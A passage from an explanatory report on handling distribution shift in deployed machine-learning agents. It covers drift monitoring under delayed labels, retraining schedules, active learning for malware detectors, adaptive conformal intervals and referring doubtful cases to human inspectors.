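where $L$ is the fastest rise in risk that the bank considers plausible. The bank has to choose $L$ itself, because changes in the inputs don't reveal it. In simulations on three fraud datasets, with $L$ set to zero, the method automated 67% to 84% of decisions, and people still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases.

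Random checks work well when errors are fairly common, as in the invented factory with bad solder, but not when errors are very rare. The invented company with a million network events a day misses about one attack every two days at its normal setting. If staff checked 1,000 random unflagged events a day, they would find a missed attack about once every five and a half years.

Even with complete labels, a change in precision can be misleading. If defects rise from 1% to 5% of joints, the invented inspection agent's precision rises from 15% to 49%, although it recognises defects no better than before. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, recommend tracking the detection rate and the rate of correctly passed harmless cases separately, because label shift affects neither. In their tests, this avoided the extra false alarms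 that monitoring the overall error rate produced under label shift.

A rare outcome may also not occur during a short period. A week without confirmed attacks has no detection rate, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Some software shows 0% or 100% instead, which can look like a sudden change in the model.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A few true labels go further when a second model labels many more cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the true labels to correct the second model's mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimated error is

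$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i)$$

Here $\tilde\ell$ is the loss calculated with the second model's labels and $\ell$ is the loss calculated with true labels. The first sum covers $N$ cases without true labels, and the second covers $n$ cases with them.

Suppose a second model checks 10,000 solder joints, and its labels imply that the inspection agent is wrong on 4% of them. Inspectors check a separate random sample of 200 joints and find that the agent is wrong on 6%, while the second model's labels imply 3%. The second model understates the error rate by three percentage points on this sample, and adding those to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of 7%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better second model makes it less noisy.

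The monitor averages these estimates over all the time since deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee holds for any type of shift and any quality of second model, but it requires a loss with a fixed maximum and at least one true label at every step. The labelled cases must also be a random sample of current data, so labels that come only from reviewed alarms don't qualify.

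In one test, the researchers gave a classifier increasingly noisy images. At each step, the new monitor got one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the test. When the researchers gave a language model harder questions, the new monitor raised an alarm about 220 steps after the error passed the limit, compared with 250 for the monitor that used only true labels.

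These improvements are modest, and the tests allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm. The monitor also reacts slowly late in a model's life because it averages the error since deployment. If a model's error is 2% for 300 days and then jumps to 10%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 4%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, even a monitor with perfect labels would take that long to raise an alarm. The method is best suited to detecting persistent degradation where random labels are easy to get, such as in a factory that can inspect a few passed parts every hour.

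### Counterfactual model testing

A rise in error doesn't reveal its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users with their listening records and enters zeros, which has no effect on who leaves. The service may need to retrain the model in the first case, but in the second it should repair the software.

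The cause also determines how to estimate the model's current performance without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the mix of users has changed. Another method, based on optimal transport, matches new inputs to old cases and reuses their labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each estimate of the F1 score was from the truth:

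| | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software enters zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than either method.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces both changes on old data with known outcomes. If the software's records show that 30% of the matches now fail, the tester enters the same zeros for a random 30% of old users. The tester then reweights the old users to match the current mix, using only inputs that the fault doesn't affect, and runs the model. Repeating the test without the fault estimates how much a repair would help. The factory whose new camera reads every displacement 10 micrometres too high could similarly add 10 micrometres to its old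 measurements.

This method requires records that identify the fault and old data that cover the current mix of cases. It also assumes that the remaining inputs and the outcomes are related to the unaffected inputs in the same way as before, so it will miss some concept shifts. It has no guarantee like the one for prediction-powered monitoring.

When Leest and colleagues simulated missing data for the music service, the method's estimates of F1 were off by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. It was usually the most accurate method on other datasets too, although assuming no change was slightly better for F1 on loan defaults with missing data. The researchers created all the faults themselves and, in the main tests, gave the method full information about them, so real faults will probably be harder to handle.

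They also followed the music service's model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults, while labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, many user profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. The method identified that correcting a change in how the software recorded payment types would have helped most. But in week 8, it missed a sharp drop in performance that the simulated faults had not caused. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, and the researchers could not establish why.

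### False alarms from the monitors

Monitors also raise false alarms. In the music service example, Leest and colleagues tested for changes in the software every week at a 10% significance level. With five independent tests and no real faults, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week could reach 41%.

The base-rate problem from security also applies here. Suppose a monitor checks a model daily, detects 90% of harmful shifts and raises a false alarm on 5% of other days. If a harmful shift is present on one day in 200, only about one alarm in 12 is correct. Staff who investigate 11 false alarms for each real one may start to ignore the monitor.

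Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay real ones. Combining signals may help. For example, a rise in a detector's alarm rate can reveal drift that does not show up in AUC, and staff could respond by labelling a small random sample before anyone changes the model. This would take some labour, but it would measure the false positive rate directly, whereas another test on the inputs would only confirm that the data had changed.

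## Retraining, adaptation and handing decisions to people

After a shift worsens an agent's performance, its operator can retrain the model, correct it with a few new labels, widen the range around its forecasts or hand some of its decisions to people. Each option needs recent outcomes or people's time, and both are usually scarce just after a shift.

### Scheduled and triggered retraining

Retraining fits a model to training data that includes recent cases. It can correct even for a concept shift, but only after people have supplied enough new outcomes. For example, with monthly retraining, the malware classifier in Canale's BODMAS test kept detecting at least 96% of malware.

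An operator who retrains on a fixed schedule has to choose the interval. Suppose that one retraining costs $R$, and that drift raises the monthly cost of the model's extra errors by $g$ for each month since the last one. With an interval of $T$ months, the average monthly cost is

$$\frac{R}{T}+\frac{gT}{2}$$

which is lowest at $T=\sqrt{2R/g}$. If $R$ is $18,000 and $g$ is $1,000, the best interval is six months, at an average cost of $6,000 a month. Retraining every month would cost $18,500 a month, and retraining every year $7,500.

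Retraining on a fixed schedule suits steady drift better than a structural break. If a break just after a retraining adds $20,000 a month to the cost of errors, a six-month schedule lets the added cost reach $120,000 before the next retraining. Retraining whenever a monitor detects drift could avoid much of this loss and save money when the data is stable.

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared retraining on every new batch of data with retraining only when a detector signalled drift. They sorted apps from five families of Android malware by date into batches of 50 for each family, and trained models to tell one family from another. A one-class detector trained on an earlier batch signalled drift when the ratio of outliers to normal cases changed by more than a set amount. A small neural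 network averaged 82.5% accuracy without retraining, 96.7% with retraining on every batch and 94.9% with triggered retraining, which required about 65% fewer retrainings than retraining on every batch.

These results probably overstate the benefit of retraining. The researchers trained each new model on the first 30 apps in a batch and tested it on the last 20, so its labels arrived with no delay. They also tuned each new model on the test apps from its own batch, but tuned the unchanged model only on those from the first batch. Telling two malware families apart is also a different task from telling malware from harmless apps.

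Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, ran a similar comparison on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans made before 2010 and predicted defaults for each year from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that retraining costs 5 units and that recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities but keeps the ranking, costs 1:

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Total cost |
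|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 2.6% | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 2.5% | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.641 | 3.2% | 12 |

After its initial training, the triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. It achieved 62% of yearly retraining's gain in AUC at 27% of the cost. The initial training seems to account for 5 of the policy's 12 units of cost. Rahman and Tabassum also stress that the policy's AUC and calibration changed least from year to year. This is a weak argument for it, because a poor model whose AUC stayed at 0.55 could be even more stable, and the difference in stability from yearly retraining was well within the uncertainty of a nine-year test.

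They also chose the drift thresholds after seeing all nine years, and they assumed that each year's defaults were known when the year ended, although a borrower who takes out a loan in December can hardly default before then. The original model learned from only the lender's first few years of loans, so retraining may have helped partly because it added more data, not because the data was newer.

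Neither study compares drift-triggered retraining with a fixed schedule that retrains about as often. The malware trigger led to retraining on about one batch in three, so the matching schedule would retrain on every third batch. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much the drift detection itself contributed. Triggers that use only the inputs also react to harmless shifts and miss some harmful ones.

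### How much history to keep

A long training history gives precise estimates while conditions last, but after a break most of it is obsolete. Suppose a forecaster estimates the level of electricity load by averaging past days, and daily load varies independently around that level with a standard deviation of 3 GW. Then the level drops permanently by 9 GW. The typical error of the estimate is:

| Days averaged | Stable conditions | Ten days after the drop |
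|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 GW | 0.95 GW |
| 100 | 0.30 GW | 8.1 GW |

A model retrained on a short history adapts faster, but its training data is more likely to miss rare events. If a type of attack occurs at random once every two years on average, a three-month window has an 88% chance of containing no examples. A model retrained on that window may stop detecting the attack, and a test on recent data would not reveal this.

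Rahman and Tabassum retrained on the previous three years of data. By 2013, that window no longer contained any loans made during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. No comparable crisis occurred during the test years, so their results can't show how much losing those examples might worsen predictions in one.

Replay is a compromise that mixes some stored older examples into each round of training. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) does this with labelled examples of older programs, because malware authors reuse code and old malware families return. But old examples help only if their labels are still right. If an IT department adopts a remote-control program that only intruders used before, replay will keep training the model to treat that program as a sign of an attack.

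### Choosing which cases to label

*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month and that an analyst can review about 80 a day. Labelling all of them would take nearly 190 analysts, each working 20 days a month. One analyst could complete a budget of 400 labels in five days.

Active learning spends a small budget on the cases whose labels are most likely to improve the model. CITADEL, a malware detector that updates every month, ranks each new app by

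$$\text{score}=(1-\hat M)+\hat D+(1-\hat C)$$

Here $C$ is the probability of the more likely class, $M$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, and $D$ is the distance to the nearest labelled app in the neural network's internal representation. The hats mean that CITADEL rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the month's apps. Analysts label the apps with the highest scores.

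With only two classes, $M$ always equals $2C-1$, so $\hat M$ and $\hat C$ are identical, although Haque and colleagues describe the three criteria as complementary. The score therefore counts uncertainty twice and unfamiliarity once. The most uncertain app scores at least 2, while the app with the most confident prediction scores at most 1, however unfamiliar it is. If a new kind of malware gets a confident "harmless" prediction, analysts will probably never see it.

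Still, choosing cases this way works far better than choosing them at random. On LAMDA, a collection of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, CITADEL missed 67% of malware when analysts labelled 400 random apps a month. With the same training method, it missed 25% when they labelled 400 apps a month selected using the score.

### Training on the model's own guesses

Most apps remain unlabelled even with active learning. Pseudo-labelling uses them by treating the model's confident predictions as true labels.

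CITADEL describes each app by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a certain permission. For each unlabelled app, it flips about 1% of the features at random and makes a prediction. If the model is at least 95% confident, CITADEL then flips about 5% of the original features and trains the model to give the same answer. If a malicious app has one familiar warning sign and one new one, and the flips remove the familiar sign, the model has to use the new one and can learn it without an analyst's help.

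*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) updates a malware detection model every month without new labels. The model's confidence was lower for malware than for harmless apps as both changed, so the method uses a separate confidence cut-off for each class. It also trains the model on blends of pairs of cases, with the labels blended to match, which improves calibration. ADAPT outperformed competing methods on five datasets of Android, Windows and PDF malware. A security team could use it while waiting for labels, but the method depends on the shift being gradual.

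Suppose a malware detector has one input, which is close to 2 for harmless apps and close to 8 for malware. It sets its boundary halfway between them, at 5. If both values rise by 2 in a month, to 4 and 10, the old boundary still labels the apps correctly, and retraining on those labels moves it to 7. The detector can keep up with a change of this size month after month. But if both values rise by 4 at once, to 6 and 12, the old boundary labels every app as malware. If the detector retrains on these labels, the next month's labels will be wrong too.

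Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it affected DroidEvolver, an earlier Android malware detector that relied on pseudo-labels. According to Alam and colleagues, its performance dropped suddenly and severely when a later study corrected biases in the original test, such as an unrealistic share of malware.

A confidence cut-off filters out uncertain predictions but still accepts wrong predictions made with high confidence. In Canale's tests, MalConv gave some harmless programs malware scores above 0.999, so a 95% cut-off would have accepted them as malware. Active learning that prioritises uncertain cases for labelling wouldn't correct such mistakes, but labelling a small random sample of confident predictions could reveal them.

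### Error rates with small labelling budgets

Haque and colleagues trained CITADEL on LAMDA's apps from 2013 and tested it on those from July 2014 to January 2025. They compared it with Chen-AL, an active-learning method that Chen, Ding and Wagner published in 2023:

| New labels a month | CITADEL: missed malware | CITADEL: false positives | Chen-AL: missed malware | Chen-AL: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
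| 0 | 74.8% | 2.9% | 83.5% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 33.6% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 30.0% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 93.5% |
| 200 | 26.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 91.2% |
| 400 | 24.0% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 89.8% |

Labeling 50 apps a month, which takes one analyst less than a day, cut the share of malware that CITADEL missed by more than half. Labeling another 350 a month lowered that share by only ten more percentage points. CITADEL also needed about 35,000 labeled apps to start with, or 40% of the 2013 apps.

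Chen-AL missed most malware without new labels. Adding them cut its miss rate to 2.5%, but it then flagged nearly every app as malware, so the miss rate alone is misleading. Haque and colleagues attribute this result to poor generalisation. However, two ordinary classifiers with the same labelling budgets also flagged around 90% of harmless apps, so the test itself may be partly responsible, for example through which apps it selected for labelling. On another dataset, APIGraph, Chen-AL flagged only 0.4% of harmless apps with 400 labels a month.

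Even CITADEL's false positive rate produces many false alarms when malware is rare. LAMDA contains 44,640 harmless apps and 23 malicious ones from 2025. At its average error rates with 400 labels, CITADEL would flag about 1,030 of the harmless apps and 17 or 18 of the malicious ones.

Amalapuram and colleagues found that the choice of which apps to label can bias a malware detector. When they selected the apps farthest from known examples, most were harmless, and the classifier got worse on later data. Their method, SEED, therefore uses half its labeling budget on the apps closest to known harmless ones and half on those closest to known malware. This is nearly the opposite of CITADEL, which favors unfamiliar apps. SEED keeps unusual but harmless apps from filling the training data, but a truly new kind of malware may go unlabeled for a long time.

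SEED starts with labels for 20% of the early data and then receives 50 to 250 new labels a month. Amalapuram and colleagues compared it with Chen-AL, which they call HCL, on malware from later months. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure that combines precision and detection rate across all thresholds:

| Dataset and new labels a month | SEED | Chen-AL, 20% of early data labelled | Chen-AL, all early data labelled |
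|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, 100 | 0.810 | 0.613 | 0.795 |
| AndroZoo, 50 | 0.839 | 0.536 | 0.807 |
| AndroZoo, 100 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.879 |
| AndroZoo, 150 | 0.855 | 0.821 | 0.872 |
| APIGraph, 100 | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.958 |

On AndroZoo, SEED's advantage was largest with the fewest labels. It had no advantage on APIGraph, whose features group related program functions in a way that suits Chen-AL. More labels didn't always raise SEED's score. On BODMAS, it scored 0.793 with 50 labels a month and 0.777 with 200, though the difference could easily be chance because each figure averages only three runs. The score doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show how many false alarms SEED would raise at a fixed one.

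New labels can be wrong at first, because antivirus companies may revise their verdicts on a program for weeks or months. Replay would repeat these mistakes in every round of training. Amalapuram and colleagues therefore tried waiting one, three or eleven months before storing new examples for replay. A longer wait gives the labels more time to settle, but it also makes the stored examples more out of date, which could hurt performance after a sudden shift in the data.

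### Adaptive prediction intervals

While waiting for enough data to retrain, a forecaster can widen the prediction interval to show users that the forecast is less certain. Conformal prediction sets the interval's width from past errors. For a target miss rate of 10%, the interval extends on each side of the forecast by a distance that 90% of past errors did not exceed. If a shift makes new errors larger than old ones, the interval will miss more often than the target rate.

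Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by changing the miss rate used to calculate each interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used for forecast $t$, and $\gamma$ controls the size of each adjustment. The error term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the interval, and a success raises it by 0.005.

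Take the invented load model from the lockdown example, whose forecasts were 9 GW too high on the first day and 4.5 GW too high on the next six. Suppose its earlier errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2 GW:

| Day of lockdown | $\alpha_t$ | Interval around forecast | Forecast error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±2.0 GW | 9.0 GW | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±2.3 GW | 4.5 GW | Miss |
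| 3 | 0.010 | ±3.1 GW | 4.5 GW | Miss |
| 4 | −0.035 | Unlimited | 4.5 GW | Covered |
| 5 | −0.030 | Unlimited | 4.5 GW | Covered |

When $\alpha_t$ is negative, the method gives an infinitely wide interval. This happens for seven days in a row. Such an interval is certain to contain the outcome, but a grid operator cannot use it to decide how many power stations to run.

The method still has the right coverage on average. Adding up all the adjustments over $T$ forecasts gives

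$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Because $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, the last term shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about the shift.

But the guarantee covers the total number of misses, not when they occur. If 60 forecasts in a row succeed, $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and a break can then cause nine misses in a row before the interval becomes unlimited. The long-run average can still meet its target even though the operator had no useful warning during the break. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the intervals steadier but slower to react. With $\gamma=0.005$ and $\alpha_t$ at 0.1, a break could cause 23 consecutive misses.

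Late outcomes make this worse. Suppose that load measurements arrive a week late and that $\alpha_t$ is still 0.1 when the first ones from the lockdown arrive. The intervals have already missed on all of the first seven days. By then the model has partly adapted, and its error of 1.8 GW is back inside the original interval. The seven late measurements still push $\alpha_t$ down to −0.215, which makes the next 47 intervals in the sequence unlimited. If nobody ever discovers a missed attack, no outcome is reported and $\alpha_t$ is never corrected for it.

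### Referring doubtful cases to people

An agent can also abstain, leaving a doubtful case to a person. Suppose passing a defective solder joint costs a factory $100, rejecting a sound one costs $2, and having an inspector check a joint costs $1. If $p$ is the probability of a defect and inspectors make no mistakes, passing the joint costs $100p on average and rejecting it costs $2(1-p). Inspection is cheapest when both exceed $1, which is when $p$ is between 1% and 50%.

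But if a shift has made the model poorly calibrated, so that joints with a score of 0.5% now have a 5% chance of being defective, the agent will pass them without referring any to a person.

Some methods compare each case with the training data instead of relying on the model's probability. One method, Transcendent, sets aside programs that don't fit the patterns in the training data so that an expert can review them. In Haque and colleagues' test on LAMDA without retraining, it still missed 76% of malware and flagged 16% of harmless apps.

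If the agent does recognise unfamiliar cases, referrals rise just when staff have the most other work. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 joints a day and the agent refers 3% of them. A new product then takes over half the production, and the agent refers 20% of its joints. The inspectors also have to label joints for retraining, which takes as long as 150 ordinary inspections:

| Per day | Before the new product | After |
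|---|---|---|
| Referrals from the old product | 300 | 150 |
| Referrals from the new product | 0 | 1,000 |
| Inspections available for referrals | 400 | 250 |
| Referrals left unchecked | 0 | 900 |

After five working days, 4,500 joints are waiting. The factory could refer fewer joints, but then the agent would decide more of the cases it is least able to judge. Skipping the labelling would free 150 inspections a day but delay the retraining that could reduce referrals.

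Referral also helps only if people do better than the model on the cases they receive. The security staff tested by Moosmann and colleagues judged 83% of alarms correctly, so some referred attacks would get through even with enough reviewers.

### Preparing a fallback

A simpler model can take over without adding to anyone's workload. Bishi and colleagues, for instance, reduced errors by using a historical average for weekend traffic. The fallback should fail under different conditions from the main model. If a weather feed breaks, a load forecast based on the calendar and recent load still works. In a lockdown, however, both models may forecast Monday's load as if offices will reopen, so switching between them would help little.

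Operators can run the simpler model every day and record its errors, even when they don't use its forecasts. They then know how accurate it is before they need it, and they can set a rule for switching, such as when it beats the main model by a certain margin three days in a row. Without a rule, staff have to argue about whether the main model has failed while they are still using its forecasts to set the schedule.

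Every referred case also needs a default for when nobody reviews it in time. A factory can hold unchecked boards in storage, provided it has set aside the space and allowed for late deliveries. A grid operator needs a schedule by a deadline, so the default must be a forecast, perhaps with extra power stations on standby. A security team that blocks suspicious traffic by default may stop an attack but could also shut down legitimate business, so managers need to decide beforehand which computers they are willing to disconnect.

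The factory in the example would need capacity for 900 more inspections a day. It could train other staff as inspectors before production of the new product starts, or introduce the product gradually. If the new product made up only 5% of output at first, the agent would refer 285 of the old product's joints and 100 of the new one's each day. The inspectors could handle all 385 if they did the labelling at another time.

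People who take over from an agent also need practice and clear authority. Operators who have accepted the model's forecasts for years may be slow or inaccurate at making their own, so they should sometimes forecast without seeing the model's. One named person should be able to suspend the agent, and everyone who acts on its output should have to confirm that they know it has been suspended. Otherwise someone may act on an alert that reviewers have already cancelled, as the principal did at Kenwood High School.

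The plan also needs a rule for returning control to the main model. The operator can keep running the model in the background and compare its predictions with new outcomes, including outcomes from randomly chosen cases that would normally go unchecked. A fall in referrals is not enough reason to return the model to service, because retraining on its own guesses may have made it confident about the same mistakes.
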